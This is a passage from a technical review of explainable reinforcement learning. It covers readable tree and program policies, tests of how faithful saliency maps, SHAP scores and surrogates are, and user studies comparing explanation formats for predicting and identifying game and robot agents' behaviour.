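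With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Trees limited to single inputs performed far worse at every size. On the robot tasks, INTERPRETER matched the networks on HalfCheetah and the swimming robot but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. It also failed on Tennis until its developers distilled one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a line of code to switch between them. Together, the two programs did better than a single 64-node program.

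Being able to edit the program matters most when the reward is wrong. According to Seaquest's manual, players should rescue divers, but the game gives no points for picking one up, so both the network and the program copied from it tended not to bring them to the surface. Adding one line, which sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost always the same, so the mistake did not show in the score. Correcting that input maintained the score in the normal game and prevented a collapse in a version where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball.

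Marton and colleagues found a similar fault by reading a tree. Their agent had to cross a grid with lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree had few rules beyond following the wall and avoiding lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with neural networks. Training with random positions fixed the problem. Training reward alone would not have shown the benefit of reading the tree.

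### Where the limit lies in 2026

For tasks with up to about 30 named inputs, an engineer can now reasonably expect a tree or a set of formulas to earn about as much reward as a network of similar size. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a tree with a single test performed comparably to the network it replaced in planning bridge maintenance, and an agency could add its own legal trigger for repairs. Other tasks still require a compromise between performance and readability. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) reports that deeper scheduling programs can perform better but become hard to understand, and caps their depth at four.

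Readable policies are harder to use on robots with many joints, but the policy doesn't have to control every joint. *Cognition to Control* (2026) describes humanoid robots that help people carry loads. The policy outputs 11 adjustments, and a separate controller controls the whole body. Replacing the policy's network with an oblique tree lowered the success rate with three carriers from 74.7% to 70.3%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extracted rules with a linear formula for each continuous action, and needed only two rules to match the network on the continuous version of Mountain Car. Their largest task has 17 inputs and six actions.

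Language models that write programs have further raised the scores that readable policies can reach. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a list of objects and their speeds, lets it write a Python policy, and shows it the resulting game so that it can revise the code. Its first attempts at Pong steered the paddle towards the ball's current position. A revision aimed for where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to 18. The programs beat a network trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, while the network won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These scores come from the best single game in each run, which favours policies with erratic results, and 72% of the games scored below the best up to that point.

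Space Invaders has 188 inputs in the version that Kohler and colleagues used, more than Seaquest. But Ahmed and colleagues group the objects by type, so a program can handle every bullet with the same few lines. Having many inputs is therefore less of an obstacle for programs than for trees, at least when many of the inputs describe similar objects. Nobody has yet tested this on Seaquest, where the small policies failed, because it was not among the six games.

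Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, let a coding agent read the simulator's source code. Its programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on a range of tasks, including team battles in the strategy game StarCraft, and needed much less experience. A heat pump or a real junction has no source code to read, so the method then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Freely written code may also grow long. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) restricts programs to a small language designed for games. Across 14 games, a systematic search in that language beat a coding agent working alone, and the best results came when the agent sketched the program and the search filled in the gaps.

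The case for keeping a neural network is clearest when the input is raw images. Panda and colleagues say their trees are unsuitable for such input, because a tree needs so many leaves to recognise complex shapes that it loses its advantages.

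## Whether an explanation reports what drove the decision

Engineers who keep a neural network, as they usually must when the input is raw images, can only explain its decisions post hoc. Such an explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong, and the error is hard to notice because nobody knows the network's real reasons. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, by changing something the explanation marks as important and observing how the agent responds.

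### Claims drawn from heat maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. It found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers, and 40 of them went beyond what the agent was looking at to propose what it had learned. Further experiments supported only three of the 46 claims. Some claims seem impossible to test, such as one that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

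Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations they had formed from heat maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar. They used a version of the games in which researchers can move objects or change values, and the game then draws a normal screen. Blurring part of an image, by contrast, can produce a picture the game would never show.

In Breakout, a player can clear a column of bricks to make a tunnel and send the ball through it to the top of the screen. Atrey and colleagues tested whether a saliency map that was bright around such a tunnel showed that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the map became less bright around the tunnel, and when they shifted them to the right, it became brighter. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore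 depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to follow a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it did not show which false scores would badly harm the agent's play.

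The third explanation was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter when close. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this impression. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and brightness was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

Two of the three explanations therefore failed, and the maps weren't enough to confirm or reject the third, about the score. These results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout map, for example, might be accurate for a network that responds to tunnels in only one part of the screen. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. They tested only one training algorithm and two games, but found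 similar problems with three kinds of saliency map.

### Masking, noise and stability

Designing an experiment for every claim takes a lot of work. XRL-Bench, which Xiong and colleagues released in 2024, instead scores explanation methods automatically. It compares seven methods on four tasks with numerical inputs (Lunar Lander, cart-pole, Flappy Bird and a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs) and five of those methods on Breakout and Pong, where the input is the screen image.

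Suppose a lander's network chooses to fire the main engine, and an explanation ranks vertical velocity as the most important input and the left leg's contact flag as the least important. The benchmark would test this ranking in five ways. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Measure | Test | Result | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking important inputs (AIM) | Set vertical velocity to 0 in 100 states | The action stays the same in 20, so the score is 0.20 | Lower |
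| Masking unimportant inputs (AUM) | Set the leg flag to 0 in 100 states | The action stays the same in 90, so the score is 0.90 | Higher |
| Noise in important inputs (PGI) | Change vertical velocity slightly, twice | The Q-value moves from 50 to 46 and to 55, an average change of 4.5 | Higher |
| Noise in unimportant inputs (PGU) | Change the leg flag slightly, twice | The Q-value moves from 50 to 49.5 and to 50.5, an average change of 0.5 | Lower |
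| Stability (RIS) | Change the inputs by 1% and explain the decision again | The importance scores change by 3%, a ratio of 3 | Lower |

The benchmark repeats the masking and noise tests with the top two inputs, the top three and so on, then combines the results into one number. To measure stability, it uses the largest ratio found near each state.

TabularSHAP, which explains a collection of trees that imitates the network, came first in seven of the eight masking tests. SARFA came first in the other, a Flappy Bird test, with 0.573 to TabularSHAP's 0.566. In the eight noise tests, TabularLIME, the benchmark's version of LIME, came first four times, integrated gradients twice, and GradientSHAP (a blend of SHAP and integrated gradients) and TabularSHAP once each. This table gives four of the 16 tests, with the best score in bold.

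| Method | Cart-pole: masking important inputs (lower is better) | Cart-pole: noise in important inputs (higher is better) | Basketball: masking important inputs (lower is better) | Basketball: noise in unimportant inputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **0.134** | 0.452 | **0.214** | 0.662 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.651 | 0.337 | 0.712 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | **0.655** | 0.326 | 0.690 |
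| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.654 | 0.323 | 0.688 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.503 | 0.361 | 0.665 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.411 | 0.364 | 0.680 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.215 | **0.274** |

On cart-pole, TabularLIME was the worst method on one test and nearly the best on another. TabularSHAP led both masking tests on the same task, but the noise test suggests that its ranking was partly backwards. Noise in the inputs it ranked as unimportant changed the network's output by 0.522, while noise in the inputs it ranked as important changed it by 0.452.

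Xiong and colleagues conclude that, for the image games, gradient-based methods are much more faithful than methods that alter the image. Their Breakout results mostly support this. But in Pong, SARFA and perturbation saliency scored 2.375 and 2.346 for noise in important pixels, ahead of DeepSHAP (2.271) and integrated gradients (2.213).

They also call DeepSHAP the most stable method, although it came first on only two of the four numerical tasks and one of the two games. Stability is weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that gave the same scores in every state would be perfectly stable without explaining any of the agent's decisions.

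The differences in running time are easier to interpret. On the lander, every method explained a decision in under 0.15 seconds. On the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per decision, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME each took about 10 seconds. DeepSHAP was the fastest method for Breakout, at 0.234 seconds per screen.

### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the benchmark's weaknesses come from its design. Xiong and colleagues developed TabularSHAP themselves. They also ranked inputs by both signed and absolute scores, then reported the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and they can't benefit from this choice.

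Masking can also create states that the agent never meets. If a lander is resting on the pad, setting its leg-contact flags to zero describes a craft that sits on the ground without touching it. In cart-pole, however, setting everything to zero describes a motionless, upright pole, which is an ordinary state. The problem appears serious in Pong. Even when the benchmark masked the supposedly unimportant pixels, the agent kept its action only about 15% to 17% of the time, roughly as often as if it had chosen among the six actions at random.

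A test can also favour methods that resemble it. LIME changes the inputs slightly and records the effect on the output, much as the noise tests do, so its good results on those tests are unsurprising. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* leaves out a deletion test for this reason. Its test starts with a completely altered image, restores the most important parts first, and measures how the agent's confidence recovers.

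Better engineering won't remove all the disagreement, because the tests measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose an agent's probability of braking is 0.6 if at least one of two altimeters shows a low height, plus 0.3 if the craft is falling fast. All three signals are present, so the probability is 0.9. One explanation names only the first altimeter, and another names only the falling speed.

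| Explanation | Probability without the named input | Probability with only the named input |
|---|---|---|
| First altimeter | 0.9 | **0.6** |
| Falling speed | **0.6** | 0.3 |

Removing the falling speed lowers the probability, while removing one altimeter leaves it unchanged because the other still works. A removal test therefore ranks the second explanation higher, but a test that keeps only the named input ranks the first higher. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer preparing for sensor failures needs the removal test, and one who wants to know which readings are enough to trigger braking needs the other.

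Attribution methods can disagree for a similar reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues, who found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way before concluding that one is wrong.

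None of these tests compares an explanation with the true mechanism. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) try to make that possible by rebuilding the Atari console in a form that gradient methods can analyse. Their version reproduces the memory and screen of the reference emulator exactly in 64 games. Researchers can now check whether a method correctly identifies which part of the console's memory produced a pixel. Maier and colleagues haven't yet ranked any methods, and a method that explains the console correctly may still fail on an agent's network. Greydanus and colleagues came closer to what an engineer needs when they added hint pixels to Atari frames, because they knew what the agent had learned from.

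### Surrogates that differ where it matters

A surrogate can also fail by choosing the same action as the network in almost every state but a different one in the few that are dangerous. In the Flappy Bird data that Xiong and colleagues collected, the agent flapped about once for every ten times it did nothing. A surrogate that never flaps would match it in about 91% of states, but the bird would fall to the ground. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of Qian and colleagues' agents took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it perfectly and the comparison was uninformative.

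The weights that VIPER uses to train trees can also help test a surrogate, because they measure how much a mistake could reduce the return. Suppose a surrogate matches the lander's network in 99 routine states with a weight of 2 each, but not in one state just above the ground with a weight of 150. Its ordinary agreement is 99%, but its weighted agreement is 198 out of 348, or about 57%, which is a much better warning of the mistake near the ground.

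Farooq and Iqbal (2026) faced this problem with simulated drones that search a grid for targets, in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They distilled the networks of a five-drone team into decision trees, which chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of states. They then used model-checking software to calculate a 0.3% probability of a collision when the trees control the drones, under their limit of 1%.

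To apply this result to the networks, they had to allow for the disagreements. In the worst case, every disagreement causes a collision. The collision probability *p* then satisfies

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of states in which tree and network differ. With 200 steps and a disagreement of 0.021, the limit is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, even though 97.9% agreement sounds high.

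Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The evidence that the networks are safe comes from this simulation, not from the proof about the trees. The trees were less accurate about the mission, predicting that the team would capture all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, while the networks did so in 48.2%.

Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, and Farooq and Iqbal say this is why the collision figures matched so well. But this percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often drones come that close. The disagreements within that distance make up about 0.15% of all states, so if drones were that close in 1% of states, the trees would be wrong in about 15% of them.

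High agreement may also disappear in unfamiliar conditions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of neural networks can match the originals on familiar inputs but match them less well on new kinds of input. The study isn't about reinforcement learning, but the same risk applies to agents. For example, the drone results apply to random starting positions like those in training, and may not hold if the drones start close together.

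A surrogate that always chooses the same action as the network may do so for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and attributes the remaining differences in their SHAP scores to the type of model. TabularSHAP's trees could therefore imitate the network perfectly and still rely on different inputs.

One remedy is to train the surrogate to resemble the original network. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that methods for extracting readable policies usually aim for high reward, and it adds a term that rewards similarity to the original network.

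### Letting the explanation drive

Researchers can test an explanation of a whole policy by letting it choose the agent's actions and observing how the agent behaves. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) does this for cart-pole with a policy graph, which groups states by simple descriptions such as "pole falling left" and "cart moving right". For each group, the graph records how often the agent takes each action and which group comes next. A user can predict what the agent will do in a given situation by looking up the most frequent action.

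Climent and colleagues built a graph from 2,000 recorded runs and used its answers to control the cart. With the ten descriptions proposed in earlier work, the pole often fell or the cart left the track. They realised that the network had learned to recognise a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving with it. None of the ten descriptions covered this, so they added two that did, one for each side. The earlier work had compared its explanations with sentences written by experts, which had not revealed the gap.

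They then trained 105 agents and built a graph for each. They tested mixed controllers that randomly chose which of two policies to follow at every step. If the graph's actions fitted the network's strategy, mixing the two should do little harm.

| Controller | Runs in which the pole stayed up for 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Network | 78.65% |
| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Network and graph, mixed | 72.95% |
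| Network and random actions, mixed | 5.54% |
| Random actions | 0% |

The graph was nearly as successful as the network, and mixing the two lowered the success rate by only about six percentage points. But when Climent and colleagues ran both controllers from the same starting positions, the correlation between them was only 0.26 for how far the cart moved and 0.55 for the movement of the pole. They conclude that the graph describes the general strategy but often fails to describe individual runs.

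The graphs outperformed the networks for agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, probably because choosing the most frequent action removes the network's occasional mistakes. This makes the graph a better controller but a worse explanation for an engineer looking for those mistakes. Engineers who use this test should therefore compare individual runs as well as success rates, and look closely at any surrogate that outperforms its network.

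It is harder to drive the agent with explanations that don't choose actions, such as SHAP scores or heat maps. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls. They can also remove the uncritical ones, which should make little difference. This resembles masking, but measures the effect on the agent's performance, not just on one output.

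### Explanations as hypotheses

Defenders of post hoc explanations can accept most of these criticisms, because they think an explanation is still useful if it suggests something to test. Beylier and colleagues use heat maps this way. They acknowledge that saliency alone can't establish whether an agent uses a feature, and that looking at a few frames makes it easy to make up a story afterwards. So besides adding up the saliency for each object, they compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat the analysis with other kinds of map and test the agents' behaviour. For example, they changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout to find out whether agents with different saliency patterns also differed in how well they coped with the change.

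Using the same set of screens throughout training also helps, because some saliency methods highlight the edges of objects regardless of what the network has learned. If the screens stay the same but the saliency map changes, the change must come from the network.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks explanations automatically. The system explains three agents that play Crafter, an open-world survival game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model first drafts an explanation from sources such as SHAP scores and selected clips, then splits it into separate claims. If one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the system can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. It keeps claims that pass such tests, removes or rewrites those that fail, and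 omits or flags uncertain ones.

To score each explanation, Kim and colleagues had another language model derive five predictions from it, such as what the agent would do after a particular change to the state, and then ran the agent to test them. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from checked explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative, which displayed the output of the explanation tools. Fluent explanations that the system had not checked scored 14% to 18%. Asking the language model to reflect on its own draft did not help either (18%), although its prose remained almost as fluent.

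This is good evidence that checking helps, but more than half of the predictions from checked explanations were still wrong. The comparison may also favour the new method, because both the checks and the final test involve editing a state and running the agent.

These checks can miss a real cause, because removing it doesn't always change the action. In the braking example, the agent would probably still brake without the first altimeter, so the system of Kim and colleagues could reject a true claim that this altimeter mattered. If removing one input doesn't change the action, an engineer should also try removing it together with any other input that carries the same information.

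## Which explanations help people, and at what

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. The running robot's tree of 9,757 nodes describes its own policy exactly, but nobody could learn the policy from it. Only tests with people can establish whether an explanation helps, and such tests are rare in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers included a user study.

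Many of these studies ask participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings are not enough. Ratings record what people think of an explanation and may shift with the wording of a question or the group that answers it. Researchers also use good ratings to claim success without testing the explanation on the task it was meant for. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, and suggest separate tests for debugging and teamwork.

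| Purpose | What to measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Can people predict the agent's next action or actions? | Can be easy to guess; reveals little about long-term plans |
| Debugging | Can they pick the agent's goal from a list? | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Debugging | Can they name its next subgoal? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal |
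| Debugging | Can they find a change to the state that would alter the action? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Teamwork | How well do person and agent complete a task together? | They may succeed without the explanation |
| Teamwork | How often do they get in each other's way or attempt the same job? | Hard to count |
| Both | How long do people take? | Very noisy |

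The explanation must not give away the answer. For example, a counterfactual explanation already names a change that would alter the action, so asking participants for such a change would only test whether they had read the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action, because people sometimes guess well without help.

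Users' ratings of an explanation are worth collecting, since people may not use one they dislike. Comparing ratings with users' performance can also reveal misplaced confidence. A user who draws a firm but false conclusion from an explanation may be worse off than one who never saw it.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers then recruited 100 people online, showed them a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

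Each participant answered four questions with each of four explanations. The first was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The second showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, in text and a chart. The third was a sentence stating the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map made with SARFA. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

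| Explanation | Correct goals | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 | 24.4% |

Participants thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the sentence, they were wrong about four times in five. They gave the lowest ratings to the expected rewards, which led to the second-highest accuracy.

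Accuracy varied widely between goals. With the expected rewards, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the sentence, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers, and choosing it that often at random would have been right for 36% of that agent's trials.

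Even with the video, participants identified the dot-eater in only 40.5% of cases, because they often mistook it for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts. They identified that agent in 69.3% of cases.

The saliency map misled people in a consistent way. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that viewers see which objects matter to the network and assume they matter for the same reason they would matter to a person. Members of the public were making the same mistake that Atrey and colleagues found in published claims about heat maps.

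The comparison was slightly uneven because a map or a sentence about one action contains little information about a goal that takes hundreds of steps to reach. The result is therefore evidence against using saliency maps to identify goals, but not against using them to find out that an agent relies on hint pixels. Towers had also helped to develop the two explanations that came first and second. Some participants said they found the instructions confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. But the video's lead of 24 percentage points over the sentence is too large for these problems to explain easily.

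Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which participants similarly did poorly on the task while feeling confident. Septon and colleagues asked people which of two agents they preferred, and Huber, Demmler and colleagues asked which rewards mattered most to an agent.

### Predicting the next action

Anderson and colleagues tested 124 students with no training in computer science or AI, in two-hour laboratory sessions. The students watched an agent play the simple strategy game with six types of reward. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. One group saw only the game. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third saw bars that split each action's Q-value by type of reward, and the fourth saw both. Students predicted each choice before seeing it and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

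No group predicted best throughout, and none improved with practice. Different explanations helped in different situations. At one point the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, largely because of the agent's own health. Everyone who had seen only the reward bars got this wrong, since the bars didn't show how much weight the agent gave its health. At another point, 77% of all students wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank, often because the tank was weak or threatened an ally. Of those who predicted correctly, 68% had seen reward bars.

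At three points, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some students with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while students with none applied a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to be right. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined.

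At four of the 14 points, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly. A study that used only such easy points and lacked this baseline could have wrongly attributed the correct predictions to its explanations.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), by Iyer and colleagues, had already reported modest results for saliency maps. Participants watched a clip of Pac-Man and judged whether a set of saliency maps belonged to it. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so people can learn to connect the maps with a scene. Predicting the agent's next move is harder. Huber and colleagues reviewed this study and Anderson's, and concluded that neither found a clear advantage for saliency maps in predicting actions.

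### The same policy as a tree, a text and a program

Explanations that contain the whole policy have a better record. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compares four formats for explaining the policy of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The policy was a decision tree of depth three, which has at most seven tests. The formats were a diagram of the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a program made of if-else statements. All four described the policy completely and exactly, so the study isolates the effect of the format.

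Each of 231 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, received one format. They watched four clips of eight seconds and chose the car's next moves from five options, first without the explanation and then with it. They also stated how confident they were. The researchers combined these answers into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

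Here δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, *c* is the confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and *a* and *b* stand for after and before the explanation. A wrong prediction therefore lowers an attempt's score more when the person is more confident in it. Suppose someone gets two of four predictions right before the explanation, always with a confidence of 0.6. The first attempt then scores 0. If the same person gets three right afterwards, always with a confidence of 0.8, the second attempt scores 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, and the final score is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6.

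People did best with the tree. They got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the paragraph, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text, according to the study's regression estimates. Compared with the simplified text, the combined score was 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program hardest to use. The format had no significant effect on their trust in the agent.

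The more computing experience people reported, the better they predicted with the tree and the program, and the more useful they found the program, relative to the two texts. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that people with little experience had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. The 2024 article claims only a relative improvement. It is therefore safer to conclude that the tree's advantage grows with computing experience than that beginners do better with text. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, or about a dozen for each format.

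Some participants with little programming experience reacted badly to the program. One said it made them "second guess" their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless". An explanation that people can't follow may therefore be worse than no explanation.

The experiment also tested the effect of first impressions. Before making their predictions, participants watched a one-minute video of the same policy, in which the car either reached the finish or crashed. Those who saw the crash viewed the agent less favourably, but they applied the explanation equally well. A team that asks for opinions soon after an accident may be measuring the effect of the accident.

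The tree in the study had only seven tests and fit easily on a screen, so the result may not apply to the trees with hundreds of leaves that some tasks require. Participants also saw the same clips twice, so practice may explain part of their improvement, although it should have helped all four groups about equally.

### Learning from a robot's mistakes

Giving people practice may matter as much as the format of the explanation. Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to correct it, which seems to help them remember the method. Narayan tried this with two simulated robots in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025). One drove a taxi to deliver a package and had to avoid mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to make its journey easier.

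All participants watched demonstrations and then took practice tests with feedback. The first group predicted the robot's path through a new grid. The second also explained its predictions in writing. The third saw a wrong path that many people had chosen in an earlier study, explained the error, and drew and explained the correct path. Everyone then predicted paths in unfamiliar grids, once immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the correct paths and also measured regret, the reward the robot would lose by following the participant's path instead of the best one. Measuring regret gives partial credit for nearly correct paths.

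Of 39 participants, 30 returned for the second test. The three groups did not differ significantly in correct paths, regret, perceived understanding or mental effort, so the results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups that wrote explanations or corrected errors improved slightly between the two tests, while the first group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign that the two techniques help people remember a policy. The second test had only 8 to 12 people per group, so the trend could easily be chance, but the study was also too small to rule out a useful effect.

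In their written explanations, most people reasoned about what the robot gained and lost, for instance whether a detour was worse than crossing the mud. They generally predicted better than those who tried to copy the demonstrations. Teaching people to think about rewards might help them, but it may also be that people who were better at the task tended to think that way already.

### Describing how the agent decides

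Predicting an agent's actions and understanding its policy are different abilities. After the 14 decision points, Anderson and colleagues asked students to describe how the agent made its decisions. They scored the answers on whether they included four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. Students who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had seen no explanation, but students who had seen only one of the two did not.

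Taken together, the participants who saw reward bars also did significantly better than those who didn't. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Reward bars and saliency maps may have drawn students' attention to different things. The eight students who noticed that the agent expected unrealistically large penalties for harming its allies had all seen reward bars. About half of all the students saw the bars, so this would rarely happen by chance. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, ten had seen saliency maps. This is weaker evidence, because if half of all the students saw the maps, a result of ten or more out of 15 would be fairly common by chance.

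Combining the explanations improved the students' descriptions of the agent, but at some decision points the students who saw the combination made the worst predictions. A developer looking for a flaw in the agent's forecasts has good reason to display both explanations. The extra information may hinder someone who must quickly predict the agent's next move. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people can ignore them when they don't need help with an easy decision.

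### Judging and comparing agents

Before releasing an agent, a team often has to choose between several versions. Huber and colleagues tested which explanations help with this choice, using their Pac-Man agents and the video summaries described earlier. Some participants saw clips of states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected as important, and others saw clips of states that were likely to occur during play. In each group, only some participants' clips included saliency maps. Participants compared two agents' performance and, in a separate task, described an agent's strategy.

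People who saw the important states did better at both tasks and were more satisfied with their summaries. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases.

The saliency maps were raw heat maps, and Huber and colleagues think a better presentation might help. But the gain may still be limited. In the studies of image classifiers that they review, people who saw saliency maps predicted a classifier's decisions better than people who didn't, but were right only about 60% of the time.

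Other experiments support using selected clips for related tasks. Huber and colleagues report that summaries of important states helped people choose the better of two agents in the original work on HIGHLIGHTS, and helped people decide whether to trust an agent in particular situations in a study by Huang and colleagues. Clips selected by several other criteria helped people find the situations in which an agent needed more training. All these tasks required people to judge behaviour, which the clips showed directly.

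### Charts, animations and text

Videos are less suitable for looking up facts. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) asked 116 people recruited through university mailing lists about a team of robots on a search and rescue mission. A typical question was which robots must work together to remove an obstacle. Each person answered two questions using a chart and two using an animation of the team's most probable behaviour. The chart had a row for each robot and a column for each step at which the team completed a task.

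Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of two questions correctly with the chart, compared with 0.9 with the animation. But of their seven ratings, including satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the chart. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move.

The questions favoured the chart because it listed the robots that completed each task together. Viewers of the animation had to notice and remember this themselves. The animation might do better on a question about whether a robot takes a strange route.

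A second part of the study compared two kinds of written answer to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" One came from an existing method by Hayes and Shah, which searches for the shortest logical condition that covers all the relevant states. Its answer mentioned whether a ground robot had detected a fire or an obstacle, which has nothing to do with the rescue, and left out that the drone needs a ground robot's help. The other came from a new version of the method, which first removes irrelevant robots and facts and accounts for the need for cooperation. On average, participants answered 5.2 of six questions correctly with the new version and 2.3 with the old one. They also rated the new version higher on all seven scales.

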